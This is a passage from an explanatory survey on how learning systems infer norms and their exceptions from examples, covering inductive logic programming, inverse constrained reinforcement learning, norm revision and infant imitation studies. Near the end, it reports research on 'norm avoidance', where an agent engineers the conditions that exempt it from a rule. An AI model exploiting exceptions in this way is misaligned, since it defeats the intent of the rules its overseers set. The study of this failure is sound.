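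*Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare*, a follow-up by Li, Petruchik and colleagues (2024), applies a similar update to simulated doctors, using records from a vertigo clinic in Rostov-on-Don. The doctors have to learn two protocols (using three standard diagnostic tests and attending regular teaching sessions) and ignore six irrelevant norms drawn from a list of 30. The paper tackles the surplus norms differently, by having the doctors try out each norm they infer and adjust their confidence in it according to how well it works. Li and colleagues report that the doctors learned both protocols without becoming confident in any invalid norm.

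This test was easier than the orchard because it had far fewer candidate norms. The simulation also rewarded doctors for following the two protocols and penalised them for breaking either, so trying out a norm came close to revealing directly whether it was correct. The method does not address the farmers' problem, because it assumes that agents who hold a norm never break it. If a doctor missed a teaching session to treat an emergency, the method would count that as evidence that attendance was optional.

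## Birds that do not fly: searching for a pattern in the exceptions

Inductive logic programming is a branch of machine learning that learns if-then rules from examples. The learner receives background facts, such as "Tweety is a bird", along with positive examples, where the thing to be learned is true, and negative examples, where it is false. It looks for rules that, combined with the background facts, imply every positive example and no negative one. *XAI-LAW* (2026), a tool for modelling legal decisions, uses this method to learn legal rules.

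The method suits norms because it can learn defaults. "Birds fly" is false as a universal statement, since penguins don't. A default rule keeps the generalisation and makes room for exceptions:

- *X* flies if *X* is a bird and *X* is not abnormal.
- *X* is abnormal if *X* is a penguin.

"Not abnormal" means only that the learner cannot prove *X* abnormal. If the learner knows only that *X* is a bird, it concludes that *X* flies, but it withdraws that conclusion if told that *X* is a penguin. The rule for the hospital ward has the same form. A nurse who enters a room washes her hands unless the entry is abnormal, and an entry is abnormal in an emergency.

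The learner that watched travellers made the same allowance for every departure from the ban, so it could not tell doctors on call from people who forgot it. A learner of default rules first checks whether the departures have something in common.

### Swapping the examples

Shakerin, Salazar and Gupta (2017), in *A New Algorithm to Automate Inductive Learning of Default Theories*, present an algorithm called FOLD. Their example has two birds that fly, Tweety and Et, and two animals that don't, a cat called Kitty and a penguin called Polly. FOLD works as follows:

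1. Start with the most general rule, "everything flies".
2. Add the condition with the highest information gain. The gain is *t* × (log₂ of the share of positive examples after adding the condition − log₂ of the share before), where *t* is the number of positive examples that the rule still covers. "Is a bird" keeps both flyers and raises their share from 2 in 4 to 2 in 3, a gain of 0.83. The rule no longer covers Kitty.
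3. Repeat until no condition helps. The rule still covers Polly, who is a bird, and no other condition would exclude her while keeping the flyers.
4. Swap the lists, so that Polly is the positive example and the flying birds are the negative ones. Run the whole algorithm again. It finds "is a penguin".
5. Attach this to the default as an exception, which gives the two rules above.
6. If no condition picks out the remaining examples, list them by name and treat them as noise.

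In step 2, FOLD can add "is a bird" but not "is not a cat". FOIL, the older algorithm it extends, has no such restriction and learns that anything flies if it is neither a cat nor a penguin. This rule fits all four animals but also implies that stones fly.

Because step 4 runs the same algorithm again, an exception can have its own exceptions. FOLD learned from 7,724 mushroom records that mushrooms with narrow gills are poisonous unless the gills are also crowded. Those with crowded gills are still poisonous if their stalk shape is "enlarging". Shakerin and colleagues count four rules for poisonous mushrooms, compared with nine from other systems. Their count leaves out the five rules that define the exceptions, so FOLD also produced nine, although its rules were shorter.

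Gómez and Chesñevar's *Integrating Defeasible Argumentation and Machine Learning Techniques* describes a 1997 system by Inoue and Kudoh that already searched for exceptions recursively.

Shakerin and colleagues tested FOLD-R, a version of FOLD that also handles numbers, against an established system called Aleph on ten standard datasets. FOLD-R was more accurate on six, equal on three and less accurate on one. Some differences were only one percentage point, which means little when results varied by up to five points between test runs. The largest difference was on a dataset of 125 credit records, where FOLD-R learned four rules with exceptions and scored 81% to Aleph's 53%. The systems scored within a point of each other on the two datasets where the paper says FOLD-R learned no rules with exceptions, so the exceptions probably explain much of the gain.

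However, accuracy does not show whether FOLD-R separated exceptions from noise correctly, because nobody had marked which records were errors or deliberately added errors for the experiments.

### The jet

Shakerin and colleagues then add a jet to the list of things that fly but give FOLD no background facts about it. FOLD keeps its rules for birds and adds a separate rule, in effect "*X* flies if *X* is this jet". The paper describes the jet as noisy data.

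But the observation is correct, because jets do fly. In the paper's next example, the background facts include planes, and FOLD learns that planes fly unless they are damaged. If FOLD had been given just one more fact in the earlier example, that the jet is a plane, "is a plane" would have had a gain of 0.74 and "is a bird" only 0.30. FOLD would then have started with the rule "planes fly", which covers the jet.

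Which examples FOLD treats as noise therefore depends on its vocabulary. If the ward's records have no entry for emergencies, a nurse who skips washing to save a patient looks the same as one who forgot to wash. The learner then misses a justified exception, and its rule is too strict. The vacuum-cleaning robot's learner had the same difficulty when it had no term for a low battery.

FOLD relies on the idea that noise has no pattern but exceptions may have one, which Shakerin and colleagues take from Srinivasan, Muggleton and Bain. This is reasonable for faulty records, but people's errors often have a pattern too. If nurses fail to wash their hands whenever the dispenser is empty, FOLD could learn "unless the dispenser is empty" as readily as "unless there is an emergency". The pattern shows when people depart from a norm, but not whether the norm still applies in those circumstances.

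FOLD also needs very little evidence for a pattern. In another of the paper's examples, FOLD-R uses 14 days of weather data to learn when somebody plays tennis. The learned rule is that she plays at temperatures up to 75 degrees, except on rainy, windy days and on sunny days with humidity of at least 95%. The humidity exception is based on a single day.

A single error with no distinguishing feature may cause worse trouble. If it is the only departure from the default, the published FOLD pseudocode finds no exception and then lists the *conforming* examples by name, which destroys the default. Shakerin (2019), in *Induction of Non-monotonic Logic Programs To Explain Statistical Learning Models*, says FOLD lists the noisy examples, but his pseudocode also lists the conforming ones. He also adds a limit on rule length and a criterion that weighs the length of the whole description, partly to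 identify noise.

Later versions were designed mainly to run faster and produce shorter rule sets. *FOLD-R++* (Wang and Gupta, 2021) introduces an exception ratio, which sets the point at which the learner stops refining the default and starts looking for exceptions. At a ratio of 0.5, the learner switches once there are at most half as many departures as conforming cases. On census data about income, this reduced the output from hundreds of rules to 13 and the training time from about ten minutes to ten seconds.

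The ratio resembles a noise tolerance, but FOLD-R++ still searches the departures for a pattern instead of ignoring them. FOLD-R++ stops when a new rule would cover no further examples, and leaves the rest unexplained. *FOLD-RM* (2022) extends the method to more than two categories and *FOLD-TR* (2022) extends it to ranking, but none of these changes supplies a missing fact about a jet.

### Putting a price on exceptions

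Law, Russo and Broda (2018), in *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs from Noisy Examples*, make the learner pay both for complicated rules and for unexplained examples. Each example carries a penalty, and the score of a set of rules is:

score = length of the rules + penalties of the examples they fail to cover

Their system, ILASP3, finds the rules with the lowest score. A designer who is certain of an example can give it an infinite penalty, which forces the rules to cover it.

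Length is roughly the number of literals, the basic statements from which a rule is built. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, count "*a* if *b*" as two literals. By that count, an exception for penguins adds three, one for "not abnormal" in the default and two for "abnormal if penguin".

The learner should add the exception if it removes more in penalties than it adds in rule length. At a penalty of 1 per example, three non-flying penguins only balance the added length, so the learner needs four. At a penalty of 10, one penguin is enough. If the learner may write "not a penguin" directly into the default, the exception adds only one literal, and two penguins are enough even at a penalty of 1. The designer's choice of notation therefore affects how many departures from the default the learner needs to see.

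Law and colleagues tested the method by deliberately mislabelling some examples. In one test, ILASP3 had to learn which graphs contain a route that visits every point once and returns to the start. With up to 200 graphs to learn from and 20% of the labels wrong, its average accuracy was well over 90%. It did similarly well at learning somebody's preferences between journeys, where its accuracy was still just under 80% with 40% of the comparisons wrong.

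These results show that the method copes with random errors. Justified exceptions are not random, but if they are rare, a learner that discounts random errors may discount them too. In one test, ILASP3 had to learn from video footage when two people start or stop meeting. The set of people meeting changed in only 22 of 24,530 pairs of consecutive moments. Law and colleagues gave those 22 a penalty of 100 each, because at a penalty of 1 the system would probably have treated them as noise and learned no rules.

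They could do this because they knew in advance which examples mattered. Someone learning a community's norms does not know which departures deserve a high penalty, because that depends on which ones are justified.

Parac and colleagues face the same problem with an agent that learns the structure of a task from unreliable sensors. They warn that the agent may lose valid but rare behaviour because it looks like noise. To prevent this, they generate extra examples from the rules the agent already has, so that it does not forget a route to the goal that it has stopped using. This would protect exceptions that a norm learner had already learned, but would not help it find new ones.

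### Bags in a reading room

A small invented case shows how the two methods differ. A library requires visitors to leave their bags in a locker, but exempts staff and anyone carrying medicine. The learner does not know the norm. It watches 28 people enter the reading room:

- Twelve have a bag and use a locker.
- Ten have no bag and use no locker.
- Four members of staff carry their bags in.
- Ben, a visitor, carries his bag in because it contains insulin.
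- Ann, a visitor in a red coat, forgets about the lockers and carries her bag in.

The learner is trying to predict who uses a locker from background facts about bags, staff, medicine and red coats. None of the twelve locker users wears a red coat or carries medicine. The table gives the score of each possible rule if the learner writes its exceptions with "abnormal", as FOLD does. The first exception adds three literals, and each later one adds only two because "not abnormal" is already in the default.

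| Rule | Length | Cases wrong | Score at penalty 1 | Score at penalty 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 12 | 12 | 120 |
| People with bags use a locker | 2 | 6 | 8 | 62 |
| … unless they are staff | 5 | 2 | **7** | 25 |
| … or carry medicine | 7 | 1 | 8 | 17 |
| … or wear a red coat | 9 | 0 | 9 | **9** |

At a penalty of 1, the learner finds the exemption for staff but not the one for medicine, so its rule is too strict. Raising the penalty to 10 adds the medicine exemption but also exempts people in red coats, which makes the rule too loose. No single penalty produces the correct rule, because the medicine and red-coat exemptions each explain one departure and each add two literals. The learner therefore either includes both or omits both.

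FOLD behaves like the learner with the high penalty. It first makes "has a bag" the default condition. After swapping the lists, it finds "staff", and then treats medicine and the red coat as patterns too, because each applies to someone who departed from the rule and to no one who followed it.

Suppose the facts include nothing about medicine or coats. FOLD then lists Ann and Ben by name, and the penalty learner adds a penalty of 1 for each of them, so both methods treat Ben's justified exception the same way as Ann's mistake.

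Watching more people would help if the recorded facts include the difference. If somebody in a red coat used a locker, the exception for red coats would fail, and if more people carried insulin past the lockers, the exception for medicine would soon be worth adding at a penalty of 1. But more watching cannot show whether staff have permission or habitually ignore the norm, just as it cannot rule out that the driver is reckless whenever her siren is on. Both methods learn who uses a locker, but the learner needs other evidence, such as a reprimand at the door, to find out who is required to use one.

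### How far an exception reaches

A learner can also find a genuine exception but apply it too narrowly or too widely. *DeFAb* (Cooper, Sadhu and Velasquez, 2026) illustrates this with a penguin that contradicts "birds fly". If the learner exempts only that penguin, it will be wrong about the next one, and if it exempts all birds, it will lose its correct predictions about those that fly. In the reading room, exempting only Ben would be too strict for the next visitor with insulin, and exempting every visitor would abolish the norm.

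DeFAb is a set of reasoning tasks built from biological data, some of which ask for an exception to a rule. A checker accepts an exception if it removes the mistaken prediction and leaves the others intact. When Cooper and colleagues gave the checker deliberately broad exceptions, it rejected them in 34 of 36 tasks that asked for an exception. But it accepts an exception that names only the case at hand, and simple mechanical repairs solved all 336 tasks in the evaluation. Solving the tasks is therefore no evidence that a learner has found a pattern. Cooper and colleagues are developing a version that also tests the exception on similar cases to which it should apply.

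*ABD* (Batzoglou, 2026) tested exceptions on new cases. It gave eleven language models small artificial worlds in which some objects broke a default, and asked for one rule that would mark the abnormal objects while marking as few as possible. When the facts were complete, the models' main problem on new worlds was that their rules marked too many objects as abnormal, with an excess roughly double that in the worlds they had seen. In norm learning, the same error would mean too many exemptions.

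In a harder version, some facts were missing and the rule had to work whatever those facts turned out to be. Rules that worked on the original worlds often failed outright on new ones. A learner should therefore test an exception on people it has not watched before relying on it.

### A robot that learned what not to touch

A learner may also get its examples from people who tell it what it may or may not do. Tan Zhi-Xuan, who later worked on the orchard agents, co-wrote *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2018), which describes a robot that learns norms about other people's property from permissions and prohibitions for particular objects, such as "you may pick up object 3" or "don't throw away object 2".

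The robot treats any action as allowed unless a rule forbids it. If somebody forbids an action that its rules allow, it starts with a blanket ban on that action and adds conditions, such as "if somebody owns the object", until the ban covers few objects that people have allowed it to handle. If somebody allows an action that its rules forbid, it looks for a condition that separates this object from the forbidden ones and adds it to the rule as an exception. If it finds none, it can still store the permission as a fact about that one object, and it checks these facts before acting. These individual permissions resemble FOLD's list of noisy examples, except that the robot treats them as valid.

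Tan and colleagues tested the system in a simulation with 20 coloured blocks. Three people owned five blocks each, and nobody owned the other five. The robot had to learn three norms: don't throw away anything that somebody owns, don't pick up the second person's blocks, and don't collect red blocks. It received permissions for all, half or a quarter of the blocks. In some trials it knew who owned what, and in others it was only 40% to 80% certain. The table gives the average accuracy of its rules over 100 trials, followed by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

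| | All permissions | Half | A quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership known | 99.5% / 0.995 | 94.5% / 0.875 | 78.7% / 0.523 |
| Ownership uncertain | 88.9% / 0.840 | 84.2% / 0.724 | 76.1% / 0.519 |
| No learning, everything allowed | 58.3% / 0 | 58.3% / 0 | 58.3% / 0 |

(The paper's text gives the middle condition as 75% of the permissions, but its table and discussion say half.)

Missing permissions harmed learning more than uncertain ownership did. If the quarter was a random five blocks, the robot would have seen none of the second person's blocks in about 19% of trials, and so could not have learned the norm about them. Tan and colleagues also report that with few permissions or uncertain ownership, the learned rules often differed considerably in meaning from the real ones, even though they predicted about three quarters or more of the permissions correctly.

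The simulated instructors never gave a wrong permission, and none of the three norms had an exception. The only uncertainty was about who owned the blocks, so the results do not show how the robot would handle human error.

The robot does face a related choice when an instruction conflicts with its rules. Suppose it believes that it must not throw away owned objects, and somebody tells it to leave an object that seems to have no owner. Either its rules are incomplete or somebody owns the object after all. Tan and colleagues use a fixed threshold. If more than 10% of the instructions so far conflict with the rules, the robot looks for new rules. Otherwise it keeps its rules and revises its belief about the owner. If only one object in 20 is a fragile vase that nobody owns, the robot will conclude that the vase has an owner instead of learning a norm about fragile things.

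In a further test, the robot had to collect or throw away every block it was allowed to, and received a correction after each mistake. It made about six mistakes on each task. A robot that assumed everything was allowed would have made about nine when collecting and 15 when throwing away. Whenever nobody corrected it, the robot recorded its own prediction as a confirmed permission. This was safe in the simulation, where every mistake drew a correction. In a home, the robot could throw away somebody's belongings while she was out of the room and learn from the lack of correction that this was allowed.

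People can reduce these problems by giving reasons. In a demonstration with a real robot, a man stopped it from throwing away a red object by saying "No Baxter, that's mine!" From this one sentence, the robot learned that it must not throw away that object, that the man owned it, and that it must not throw away his things. It then correctly predicted that the other red objects were his too, and left them alone. The reason was useful because the robot already had a term for ownership. If he had said that the object was fragile, a robot without a term for fragility could have learned only to leave that one object alone.

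## A pothole in the road: overriding or rewriting a learned rule

When demonstrators depart from a learned rule for a good reason, the learner can keep the rule and let another consideration outweigh it, or it can rewrite the rule. *Symplex* (Deane and Ray, 2025) takes the first approach. Its simulated car has learned from expert drivers to stay on the road. New traces then show experts leaving the road to get around a pothole and driving back on.

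### Learning from what experts avoid

Symplex builds on inverse constrained reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and learns which earn the most reward. A constraint limits what it may do to earn that reward. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines the inverse task as using demonstrations of experts' behaviour to infer the constraints they follow. If the quickest route crosses a lawn but the experts all drive round the lawn, there is probably a constraint against driving on it.

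This inference works only if the learner knows what the experts want. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, point out that it is difficult to tell whether behaviour obeys a constraint, maximises a reward or does both. They therefore assume that the learner already knows the reward. This removes much of the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann identified, but the result still depends on the experts obeying the constraints. Baert, Leroux and Simoens, in *Learning Logic Constraints from Demonstration*, say that the technique yields compliant behaviour when the experts themselves comply.

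A hard constraint always forbids an action. If a car has learned "stay on the road" as a hard constraint and then learns a second one, "do not drive into the pothole", it cannot go forward without breaking one of them. Deane and Ray say that existing methods for learning readable rules produce only hard constraints and cannot adjust them when new expert traces conflict with them. They cite *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Through Logic Constraint Inference*, which extracts a compact set of rules from human behaviour in a traffic simulator and in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

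### How Symplex learns

Symplex replaces hard constraints with penalties and learns them in a loop:

1. A neural network learns by trial and error which action is best in each situation.
2. Symplex picks an action that the network favours but that appears in none of the expert traces.
3. A second program, which uses inductive logic programming, generalises this action into a rule. "Do not turn onto this patch of grass" might become "do not leave the road".
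4. Symplex subtracts a penalty from the reward for every action that the rule forbids. Newer rules carry larger penalties.
5. The network learns again with the new penalties, and the loop repeats.

In the traffic simulation, Symplex learned two rules this way: do not leave the road, and do not enter a junction on red.

Step 2 is sensitive to errors. If one expert drives into the pothole through inattention, that move appears in the traces, so Symplex can no longer pick it. A single journey could mislead Oren and Meneguzzi's first learner in the same way.

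The step does handle a different error well. Suppose one expert in 20 swerves onto the verge by mistake on a clear stretch of road. The other 19 drive straight on, so there is no reason for Symplex to penalise doing that there. There is a reason at the pothole, where no expert drives straight on. But if the mistaken swerve is the only drive along the clear stretch in the traces, it looks just like the detour round the pothole.

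### When the car leaves the road

The penalties in this example are invented. The car loses 1 point for each move and another 5 for each move that ends off the road. It starts on the square before the pothole and can reach the square beyond it in two moves by driving straight through, or in four by going round. Three of those four moves end off the road, so the car loses 4 + 3 × 5 = 19 points by going round.

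| Penalty for the pothole | Cost of driving through | Cost of going round | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 19 | Drives through |
| 10 | 12 | 19 | Drives through |
| 20 | 22 | 19 | Goes round |

The car leaves the road only if the newer rule's penalty is above 17. A penalty of 10 is too low, even though it is twice the penalty for an off-road move, because the detour takes three off-road moves.

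The result also depends on the length of the detour. If a bush beside the pothole forces the car to swing out one square wider, the detour takes six moves, five of them off the road, for a total penalty of 31 points. The car would drive into the pothole even if the penalty for doing so were 20. Yet experts who are allowed to leave the road to avoid a pothole are presumably still allowed to when a bush is in the way.

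Penalties can also let the car leave the road when it shouldn't. A shortcut across a field with three off-road moves adds 15 points in penalties, so the car will take it if it saves 16 moves. The car will break the rule against leaving the road whenever the gain outweighs the penalty.

### Two prohibitions in conflict

Deane and Ray present this as learning an exception. However, the rule that Symplex adds in their published example is another prohibition. It marks any action in front of the pothole as invalid unless the car goes in one particular direction. The notation does not define that direction, but the rule makes sense only if it is the way round. (If it were the direction of the pothole, the rule would require the car to drive into it.)

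The new rule forbids every move except leaving the road, which amounts to requiring the car to leave it. The old rule still forbids leaving the road, so the car has to break one of the two, and it breaks the one with the smaller penalty. Deane and Ray write that the agent learns to "violate the past constraint".

This resembles what van der Torre and Tan call weak overriding, in which the defeated obligation keeps some of its force. But if drivers may lawfully go round potholes, the learned rules are too strict. An inspector who used them to judge the experts would report every detour as a violation.

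The order of learning can also determine which rule takes priority, as it did in Olson and colleagues' calculus. If Symplex had learned the pothole rule first and the road rule second, the road rule would carry the larger penalty, and the car would drive into the hole.

Deane and Ray describe a way to state an exception, but it needs a person's input. When Symplex proposes "stay on the road", the user can reject the rule and direct the search towards rules that mention potholes, or supply an informative example. The result could be "do not leave the road unless there is a pothole ahead". The user must already suspect that potholes matter, so the user does the hardest part of the learning.

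The published evidence for overriding is thin. *Symplex* is a three-page extended abstract that demonstrates the pothole case but makes no comparison with other methods. The fuller paper, *Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), claims better efficiency and accuracy than existing methods at learning hard constraints. For defeasible norms, it claims only to show that they are useful. Deane's doctoral thesis on the same system, *Neurosymbolic learning of constrained behavioural policies through environmental exploration and expert interaction*, adds a test in the game Pac-Man, where Symplex learned its constraints and complied about as well as earlier agents whose designers had to write the rules by hand. The thesis also reports that human guidance led to more accurate rules sooner, and that a user study confirmed this benefit.

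### Limits that hold on average

Gaurav and colleagues soften constraints differently. If "do not use more than 3 units of energy" is a hard constraint, it applies to every trip, but as a soft constraint it limits only the average over all trips, so one trip may use 5 units if others use less. They argue that hard constraints are inadequate where chance affects outcomes, because an agent can rarely reduce the probability of a violation to zero. An average limit can also allow for sensor noise and violations by the experts.

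Their learner gives every action a cost and repeats two steps until it behaves like the experts. It first finds the behaviour that earns the most reward while keeping the average cost per trip within a fixed limit. It then changes the costs to make its own behaviour as costly as possible while keeping the experts' average within the limit. Gaurav and colleagues prove that an idealised version ends with the experts' behaviour if only one way of behaving earns the experts' reward. The practical version lacks this guarantee, but they report that it converged in their experiments.

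Like a noise tolerance, an average limit does not distinguish justified departures from errors. Suppose experts leave the road on 2% of trips, always because of a pothole, and the learner's description of the world does not include potholes. The learner can infer only that a car may leave the road on up to 2% of trips. That limit is too strict in a district where 10% of trips meet a pothole, because the car could avoid only one pothole in five. In a district with no potholes, it is too loose, because the car could still leave the road on 2% of trips to take shortcuts.

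If the learner's inputs include potholes, it could learn to assign no penalty to driving on the verge beside them. The neural networks that Gaurav and colleagues use are flexible enough to represent this exception, but rare detours create little need for it. Say one trip in 100 meets a pothole, and each detour involves three off-road moves with a penalty of 1 each. Counting these detours in full raises the experts' average penalty by only 0.03 per trip. If the limit is 0.1 and the experts incur few other penalties, their average stays well within it, so the learner does not have to exempt potholes.

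*Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2021) begins with a driver who may have to break the speed limit in an emergency. Its method learns a penalty for each violation and treats it as a negative reward. It converts rewards into probabilities much as the orchard learner did, so a 2-point penalty makes a trip about seven times less likely than an otherwise equal trip without the violation. An emergency that makes speeding worth 2 points more cancels this effect. The method can therefore predict that people speed in emergencies, but it describes them as accepting the penalty for a violation, which leaves open whether the speed limit applied to them at all.

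### Rewriting a norm from worked cases

A learner can instead change the text of the rule. *Normative Design using Inductive Learning* (Corapi, Russo and colleagues, 2011) presents a method for designers whose written norms do not work as intended. The designer supplies use cases, each with a trace and the outcome it should have, including which actions should count as violations. If the norms give a different outcome, the program looks for the smallest revision that satisfies every use case. It can delete a rule, add a fact, or add or delete a condition in a rule, and each change counts as one step.

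In their example, people exchange blocks of a computer file. Anyone who has downloaded a block must share one before downloading another, except VIPs, who may download freely. The written norms leave out the VIP exemption. They also contain a typing error that makes the rule for recognising downloads refer to people who download from themselves.

The designer's use case contains six downloads. Charlie, a VIP, downloads twice without sharing in between, and the designer marks this as not a violation. Alice, who is not a VIP, does the same later, and the designer marks her second download as a violation.

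The program's first revision added the VIP exemption correctly but deleted the condition containing the typing error. This satisfied the use case but created unwanted violations at every step. When the designer specified that Alice's violation should be the only one, the program repaired the condition. It also added a missing rule that an unlawful download counts as misuse, and misuse triggers an existing rule that ends the offender's power to download.

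So the same search found a justified exception, an error in a rule and a missing rule. It could do this because the designer had said which departures were violations. A learner that only saw Charlie and Alice download twice would not know that only one of them had permission. The first revision also shows that the smallest change that fits the examples can be wrong.

The pothole could be handled in the same way. One use case would show a car leaving the road just before a pothole, labelled as no violation, and another would show a car leaving a clear stretch of road, labelled as a violation. Adding "unless there is a pothole ahead" to the rule satisfies both in one step. However, this exempts only the first move of the detour, because on the next two moves the pothole is beside the car and then behind it. The exception has to cover the whole manoeuvre, including the return to the road.

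Temporal logic can express such sequences. *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) learns temporal constraints from demonstrations using two competing programs. One searches for formulas with a genetic algorithm, and the other learns behaviour that satisfies them.

Corapi and colleagues' method does not allow for mistakes by the designer. If the designer wrongly marks Alice's second download as lawful, the program must find a revision that permits it or fail. The method eventually finds the right norms if it has a complete set of correct use cases and a language that can express those norms, but Corapi and colleagues call this an ideal case.

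### Traces labelled good or bad

Writing out the correct outcome for every case is laborious. *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2022) uses simpler evidence, traces that are adequate or inadequate for achieving the whole system's objectives. For traffic, the objective might be to keep cars moving without accidents.

*The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (2021) deals with revising conditional norms. Each norm has a condition that brings it into force, a state that it prohibits or requires, and a deadline that ends it, as in "once on the main road, do not drive on the verge until the junction". The task is to find a norm that every good trace obeys and every bad trace violates.

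*Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) defines relaxing a norm as allowing new behaviours while still allowing all the old ones, and strengthening it as allowing only some of the old behaviours and no new ones. A revision that allows some new behaviours but forbids some old ones does neither. In the verge example, a narrower condition, a narrower prohibition or an earlier deadline would relax the norm.

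The labels indicate which change the norm needs. Suppose a city has recorded 100 trips on the main road:

| | Good trips | Bad trips |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed off the verge | 55 | 5 |
| Drove on the verge | 10 | 30 |

The norm and the labels agree on 85 trips. The ten good trips on the verge suggest the norm is too strict. If all ten went round a pothole and none of the 30 bad ones did, an exemption for potholes raises agreement to 95%. The five bad trips that stayed off the verge show obeying the norm was not enough. If those cars drove into the pothole and broke an axle, the city also needs to prohibit driving into potholes. Symplex found this additional prohibition but left the original norm too strict.

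Dell'Anna and colleagues tested their method in an urban traffic simulator and report that the revised norms were significantly more accurate than the original ones at distinguishing adequate from inadequate behaviour. This shows that labelled traces can improve a norm, although improving on a badly chosen norm is not a demanding test.

Labels give the learner examples of bad behaviour, which demonstrations alone lack. They can also turn cases where people obeyed a norm into evidence against it. A learner that tracks only departures from the norm would count the five cars with broken axles as support for "stay off the verge".

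But a label based on outcomes does not show whether anyone violated a norm. A reckless driver who crosses the verge and arrives safely may produce a good trace, while an ambulance that lawfully blocks a junction may produce a bad one. The method therefore finds norms that would serve the system's objectives, which may differ from the existing norms. This suits a city that is redesigning its traffic rules, but it could mislead a newcomer who wants to learn the current ones.

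Rare exceptions also remain hard to learn. If potholes affect three trips in 1,000, an exemption for them can improve accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points, and a few wrong labels could hide the improvement.

### When the rule itself is wrong

The experts may have been following the rule "keep to ground that will not damage the car" rather than a rule about roads. Following it usually means staying on the road and occasionally means leaving it. Going round a pothole would then comply with the rule and need no exception, just as driving through an empty junction did for the driver who only had to give way.

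A paved forecourt beside the road could serve the same purpose as the empty junction, because the two rules conflict there even without an obstacle. If experts regularly drive across the forecourt to save time, "stay on the road" is probably the wrong rule.

The number of exceptions is another clue. Under Corapi and colleagues' way of counting, exempting potholes, fallen trees and floods takes three steps, one for each. Replacing "off the road" with "on ground that could damage the car" takes two, one to delete the old condition and one to add the new one. A search for the smallest revision would therefore select the new rule once experts had gone round all three kinds of obstacle, but only if its vocabulary included a term for damaging ground.

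Symplex, as published, has more trouble with this kind of evidence because its loop adds rules and penalties without removing old ones. Even if experts drive across the forecourt, the penalty for leaving the road still applies there. The car will cross only if the time saved, or a newer rule, outweighs that penalty.

### Norms that steer learning agents

Several recent projects train agents to follow norms that people have already written. This avoids the problem of interpreting demonstrators, but the projects still show what an agent can do once it has an exception.

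One approach, normative restraining bolts, penalises violations. According to AIhub's *IJCAI2025 distinguished paper combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025), it can handle exceptions and contrary-to-duty norms, but designers have to tune the penalties by trial and error and retrain the agent when a norm changes. In the pothole example, the penalty that worked for a short detour failed for a longer one. The approach also cannot guarantee that the behaviour with the highest reward minimises violations. To address these limitations, the newer version, ordered normative restraining bolts, makes each norm a separate objective.

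Ranking the norms strictly would avoid the failure at the bush, but can cause the opposite problem. If avoiding potholes always ranks above staying on the road, the car should drive along a mile of verge to avoid one small hole. Neufeld and colleagues (2026), who train an agent to follow difficult norms in Pac-Man, discuss the shortcomings of strict rankings for conflicting norms. They offer a way to choose weights that can select behaviour by more complex standards.

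*Deontic Challenges Combined with ASP Planning* (Schmitt, 2025) combines reinforcement learning with a logical planner in a game about crossing a frozen lake. The experiments include contrary-to-duty obligations, which arise only after the agent has broken another norm. Such a planner could represent "if you have left the road, return to it" separately from the ban on leaving.

Alcaraz's thesis comes closest to stating exceptions explicitly. A reasoning program supervises the learning agent and weighs reasons that defeat a norm against reasons that reinstate it. For example, a pothole might defeat "stay on the road", and a pedestrian on the verge might reinstate it. Since designers may struggle to list all these reasons by hand, Alcaraz adds an algorithm that extracts them from data.

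He also warns of norm avoidance, in which an agent exploits the reasons that defeat a norm. In some of his tests, the agent can create the circumstances that defeat the norm. A car that may leave the road only at potholes could drive out of its way to find one beside a shortcut. Under Van der Torre and Tan's logic, the driver who created a threat so that she could speed was in the wrong, but a learner watching the car would see only that it met a pothole and went round it.

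## A lamp and a queue: how people read a departure from the rule

A learner that sees a car leave the road has to work out whether the driver had any choice. Infants may do something similar. In 2002 the psychologists György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király showed 14-month-olds an adult who switched on a lamp by pressing it with her forehead. Her hands were free when she did this for 13 of the infants, but for the other 14 she pretended to be cold and held a blanket around herself with both hands. A week later, nine of the 13 who had seen her with free hands (69%) pressed the lamp with their foreheads, compared with three of the 14 who had seen her holding the blanket (21%).

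Gergely and his colleagues think the infants considered what else the adult could have done. If her hands were free and she still used her head, the head touch probably had some advantage. If she was holding a blanket, she had no better way to press the lamp, and an infant with free hands could ignore her method. Every infant also pressed the lamp by hand, including those who copied the head touch.

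In a summary of this research, Gergely proposes that one-year-olds take a "teleological stance", in which they relate an action to its goal and the constraints of the situation, and assume that people act efficiently. This requires no idea of what the adult believes or intends, so a fairly simple learner could do it too.

The reasoning fits Bayes' rule. Suppose an adult with free hands would light the lamp with her head 60% of the time if that worked better than using her hands, and 2% of the time if it did not. Seeing her do so multiplies the odds that the head works better by 30. An adult holding a blanket would use her head almost every time in either case, so the same action leaves the odds unchanged. The orchard learner had no such way to check what an agent was able to do.

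### Distracted or reasoning?

The blanket may simply have distracted the infants. *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants* tested this idea by repeating both original conditions and adding two new ones. In one, the infants got used to the blanket before the demonstration, in a warm-up that lasted five minutes according to a press release from the Max-Planck-Gesellschaft. In the other, the adult's hands were free but the researchers added a distraction. A later study of infant memory, *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, also compared covered and visible hands. The table shows how many infants copied the head touch.

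| | Original experiment | Distraction study | Memory study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands free | 9 of 13 (69%) | 10 of 14 (71%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Hands occupied | 3 of 14 (21%) | 4 of 14 (29%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Hands occupied, blanket familiar | – | 11 of 15 (73%) | – |
| Hands free, with a distraction | – | 8 of 15 (53%) | – |

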